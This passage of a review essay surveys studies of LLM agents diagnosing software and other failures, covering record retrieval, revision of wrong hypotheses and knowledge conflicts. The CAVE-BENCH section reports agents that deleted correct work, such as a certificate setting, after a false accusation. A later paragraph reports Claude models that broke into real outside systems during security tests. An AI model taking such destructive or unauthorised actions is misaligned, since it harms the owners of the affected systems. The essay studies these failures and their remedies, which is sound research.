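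The models may have treated the questions as puzzles in which only the stated causes count, since the prompt included no instruction to consider others. They might allow for more causes when investigating a real failure. The models tested are also several generations old.

### Finding a record before knowing the cause

Software failures provide better evidence about retrieval, because companies keep records of past incidents and often establish what caused them.

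A relevant record may not exist. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) cites a finding that 36.2% of incidents with recorded troubleshooting guides occurred at least twice. The other 63.8% had occurred only once, so there had been no repeat yet in which to use their guides.

Even when the information exists, the agent may be unable to reach it. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) describes the coding agent Claude Code investigating a deadlock, in which two database operations each wait for the other to finish. The database server's log listed all the operations involved. The agent could read only the application's log, which cut the message off after the first operation, so a more capable model would have had the same truncated message.

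An agent can also overlook available information. In another of Pinto's incidents, a limit in a settings file was making messages go out too slowly. The agent had access to the file from the start but investigated six other causes first.

Searching is difficult because the agent has to choose relevant experience before it knows the cause. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), which tested diagnosis agents with and without past experience, identifies this as a practical obstacle. The benefits of past experience in that study varied between models, systems and methods of reuse. An agent with a false explanation may make the search worse by describing the problem in terms of that explanation. If the robot searches for "green button opens door", it will probably find documents about buttons.

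*Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) separates failures to find a fact from failures to use it. In one investigation of a computer attack, retrieving seven passages instead of three raised the share of relevant facts that Claude reported from 50% to 100%. In another, tripling the permitted length of the prompt raised the share from 27% to 98%. Both changes only gave the model more to read, so the main problem must have been that facts were missing from the prompt.

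In a third investigation, GPT-4 received the right passage but named a computer's account instead of a person's. Adding "not machine accounts" and a description of how machine account names end corrected the error. This worked because the researchers already knew which mistake the model was making.

### What a past incident teaches

Bui, Grintz and colleagues (2026) report the largest benefit from past records in *Using Large Language Models to Support Automation of Failure Management*. They studied 76 failures in the automated process that builds and releases SAP's HANA database. GPT-4o was given the log of each failure, along with different kinds of background information, and proposed a cause and a repair. They called a solution exact if it contained only the steps needed, and indirect if it worked but included unnecessary steps.

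| Information supplied | Exact | Indirect | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 13 | 50 |
| Description of the process | 15 | 21 | 40 |
| Instructions for handling failures | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Records of past failures | 70 | 4 | 2 |
| All three | 69 | 5 | 2 |

The records were so useful largely because they contained the answers. The researchers built the database from the same 76 failures they used in the test, and the prompt told the model to follow any recorded solution exactly. The result is good evidence that GPT-4o can recognise a failure and apply a known repair, which is valuable when failures recur, but not that records help when the cause is new.

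Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 incident reports from five cloud services for *CloudIR-Bench* and set aside 30% of each service's reports for testing. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 explained each test incident with or without the five most similar reports from the other 70%. The past reports made the models' explanations only slightly closer in meaning to the engineers' explanations. As the researchers acknowledge, this similarity measure was also a poor guide to whether the cause was right. Two explanations can name different causes but differ by only one word, as in "the button opened the door" and "the timer opened the door".

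A past incident is less useful for diagnosing a new one when their causes differ. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis*, gave Qwen3-4B, a small model, one correctly diagnosed past incident from a banking system. How much this improved its answers depended largely on whether the same component was at fault in both incidents. An accurate record can even do harm. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found that memories that resembled a new task only on the surface gave coding agents false assumptions about it.

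The banking system also shows why a record of how often the monitoring software flags each measurement, with and without a fault, might help more. The software flags unusual measurements, and the model tended to blame the component with the most extreme one. One memory measurement rose and fell so regularly that the software flagged it in 97% of periods with no fault. Even if the software also flagged it in every period with a fault, the flag would be only 1.03 times as probable during a fault as at other times, so it is very weak evidence of a fault. By contrast, the software flagged another measurement in only 17 periods over ten days, and 13 of those were during incidents.

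Nothing in the model's input distinguished these two measurements, so the model had no information about how often the sign appears when nothing is wrong, which is half of what is needed to calculate contingency. The faulty component was among the candidates in 99% of incidents but had the most extreme measurement in only 8%. Larger models also had trouble with this type of input. Across three systems, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got every requested detail right in only about 11% of incidents.

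The researchers added the missing frequencies and trained the small model on cases where it had drawn different conclusions from the same analysis. It then completely diagnosed 48.7% of the banking incidents, compared with 18.5% for a rival system that used a model more than three times as large. The training accounts for some of this gain. Still, before any failure occurs, an agent can record how often a sign appears without a fault, and that frequency bears on every later diagnosis.

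### Whether agents abandon a wrong cause

None of these comparisons measured whether a model that had already settled on a wrong cause revised that conclusion after being given a record. Studies of whole investigations come closer, but they lack a matching group of agents without the records.

Pinto studied how Claude Code handled eight database failures over ten days in a system that sends marketing messages. Pinto had directed the agent as part of the job, and later used its transcripts and the code history to identify which explanations it proposed and which it withdrew. Five of the failures depended on several processes running at once. In all five, the agent first proposed a wrong cause or a faulty repair and eventually corrected itself.

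The slow messages took the agent the longest to diagnose. It first blamed checks that the messaging system ran on each message, until a measurement showed that checking 100 messages took only 0.34 seconds. It then blamed the scheduler, but changing the scheduler made no difference. Four more explanations failed before it found the cause, a limit in the settings file. In another incident, it said it had found "the smoking gun", but the problem it had found, though real, was from weeks earlier.

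Pinto concludes that lack of access to the live system was the most common obstacle. The agent lacked this access in all five failures, and in four of them it also reasoned wrongly. Three of these errors were exposed by a measurement, a date or a repeat of the failure. The agent caught the fourth when it noticed that a line of code contradicted its guess. It gave up its wrong explanations, but usually only after new evidence ruled them out, and often after it had installed a repair that didn't work.

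The agent also kept a file of refuted explanations so that new sessions wouldn't repeat them. Pinto considers this the remedy that takes the least effort but didn't measure its effect. A human expert judged the agent's hypotheses and demanded better evidence, so the agent might not have recovered alone. A DeepSeek model handled about 79% of the calls and Claude Opus about 17%, and Pinto didn't trace individual mistakes to either model.

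In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) created 90 failures in running systems and tested agents on them. The agents diagnosed between 38.1% and 72.6% of the failures, depending on the agent and model. Brief, unrelated disturbances misled the agents at first, but they tended to recover by checking their early hypotheses. When two faults occurred together, the agents tended to explain only part of the problem.

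An agent won't recover from a false explanation if it never looks outside it. In a case from *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), an agent fixated on an advertising service whose measurements were always noisy. It examined only other services, but the real fault was in the infrastructure beneath them. The agent found the true cause when given two safeguards, neither of which contained the answer. Even finding contrary evidence may not be enough. *Graph of States* (2026) reports that in medical diagnosis, a model sometimes retrieved critical evidence without recognising that the evidence contradicted its current hypothesis.

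When models do recognise new evidence, they usually revise their estimates in the right direction. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) held a model's earlier assessment of a patient fixed and added new information about the patient's breathing. Signs of improvement lowered the estimated risk of needing a ventilator by an average of 12 percentage points when subtle and 26 when strong. The estimate moved in the right direction in 87–92% of these cases. However, the model responded unequally to improvement and deterioration, and its earlier assessments weren't necessarily wrong.

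The effects of misleading evidence can be hard to undo. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), researchers inserted evidence favouring a wrong diagnosis into each of 318 cases. This lowered the models' final accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points, and their extra belief in the wrong diagnosis persisted after they had received all the original evidence. Some persistence is reasonable, because nobody had withdrawn the misleading evidence. The models' responses to repetition are harder to justify. In 5.5–34.4% of comparisons, their next response after old evidence was repeated differed from their next response after irrelevant text was inserted, although neither added information. Random variation may explain some of these differences.

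A specific fact supplied at the right moment can be enough to correct the error. In the puzzle games, telling a model what it had missed improved its next step, but advising it to check did not. *Causely* (2026), a study of a commercial diagnosis tool by its own vendor, gives an example from software. Researchers asked an agent for the cause of an incident that had not happened. The agent found some connection errors in a log and blamed a restart 74 minutes earlier. When a tool reported "no active root cause", the agent had grounds for concluding that there was no incident, an explanation the question had excluded. But the tool had to be right, because an agent that trusted it completely would also have accepted a false report.

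### Knowing better and acting as before

A learner can accept the right explanation and still act on the old one, as Seligman did when he kept avoiding a sauce he knew was harmless. Something similar happens in language models. In 68% of 640 attempts, Qwen3-4B's final diagnosis of the banking failures did not match its own analysis of how the fault had spread.

*Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* describes an arithmetic error by a small model, Llama-3.2-3B. The model's input contained four solved problems, all of which paired the word "Tuesday" with doubling a total. A new problem used the same wording but included an instruction to ignore the doubling and give only the combined total. The model answered 122. It then identified 61 as the correct answer but still applied the doubling. The model could evidently do the arithmetic, so the examples probably caused the error.

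The model answered another question of the same type correctly when its input contained one to eight stored examples, but gave twice the correct answer when it contained twelve or more. Retrieving more records therefore won't help if they all contain the same misleading pattern.

Conversely, a model's training can override a correct record. Researchers use the term "knowledge conflict" for a disagreement between a model's weights and the text in its input. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) notes that models may rely on retrieved text too little or too much. In one programming task, the stored examples all used a function that worked with the required version of a library. Llama-3.2-3B used that function for one question, but for another it reverted to a function that the library had dropped. Its confidence was about 0.96 both times, so the score didn't show which answer was wrong.

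The researchers therefore built a detector that examines the model's internal activity before the model answers. Given one case where memory misled the model and one where it didn't, the detector ranked the misleading case higher 72–86% of the time on three sets of realistic problems. The detector needs access to the model's internals. It also needs questions designed around the suspected error, so it can't find a mistake nobody has thought of.

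Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested whether agents hold on to a correct explanation when someone gives them a false one. Their benchmark, CAVE-BENCH, contains 365 tasks in which an agent's work is correct but someone later sends a message blaming the work for a failure. The workspace contains evidence that supports the work, but the facts that would settle the question are in a system the agent can't reach. The agent should therefore leave the work alone and ask for those facts.

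In one task, a manager blames a website's certificate setting for a mismatch and asks the agent to fix it. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that no replacement certificate existed and that the site needed the setting for secure connections. It then deleted the setting, which took those connections down. Three other models with the same evidence kept the setting and asked the certificate provider to check.

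The researchers ran 14 models from 2026 in the Claude Code harness. The table shows how seven of them responded:

| Model | Accepted the accusation | Damaged the work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 7.9% | 21.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% |

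When weaker models damaged the work, they had usually accepted the blame first, as Qwen-3.5-9B did in 95% of its damaging runs. Stronger models that damaged the work had often cited the evidence in its favour first. Claude Opus 5 did this in 59% of its damaging runs, or 11.5% of all its runs.

Greater capability changes the failure without removing it, as Mao and colleagues conclude, but it also makes the failure much rarer. Claude Sonnet 5 damaged the work in 8% of the runs in which it made full use of the evidence, compared with 19% for MiniMax-M2.7. These shares are approximate because a language model rated how well agents used evidence, and its ratings differed from those of experts in about 12% of the runs the experts checked. The overall damage rates are more reliable because the researchers measured damage by replaying later events, such as 60 attempts to connect to the website.

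Some agents may have changed the work without believing the accusation, because someone in charge seemed to want a change. These agents would have no false causal model, like a child who copies a useless step to please an adult. Damage was most severe when the accusation came from a person in authority. Other agents seem to have treated the accusation as fact. When it appeared in the project's standing instructions or other background files, agents accepted it and made the destructive change in 39.7% of runs.

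Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Claude models that broke into real outside systems during security tests and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The prompt had falsely told them that they were in a simulation, so they did not infer this from an event.

Mao and colleagues reduced the damage with a written rule that required the agent to present new evidence, checkable in the workspace, before deleting or reversing verified work. For GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 across four harnesses, the share of runs with damage fell from 41.9% to 13.2%. Software that blocked destructive actions when the agent seemed to be giving in lowered it to 10.8%. The rule may have worked better than general advice to check because it specified which actions needed evidence and what evidence would be enough.

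However, every accusation in CAVE-BENCH is false, so an agent that never changed anything would get a perfect score. Suppose the robot had labelled the green button "opens door" and a visitor objected that the door runs on a timer. If the robot couldn't see inside the wall, it would keep the label under the same rule.
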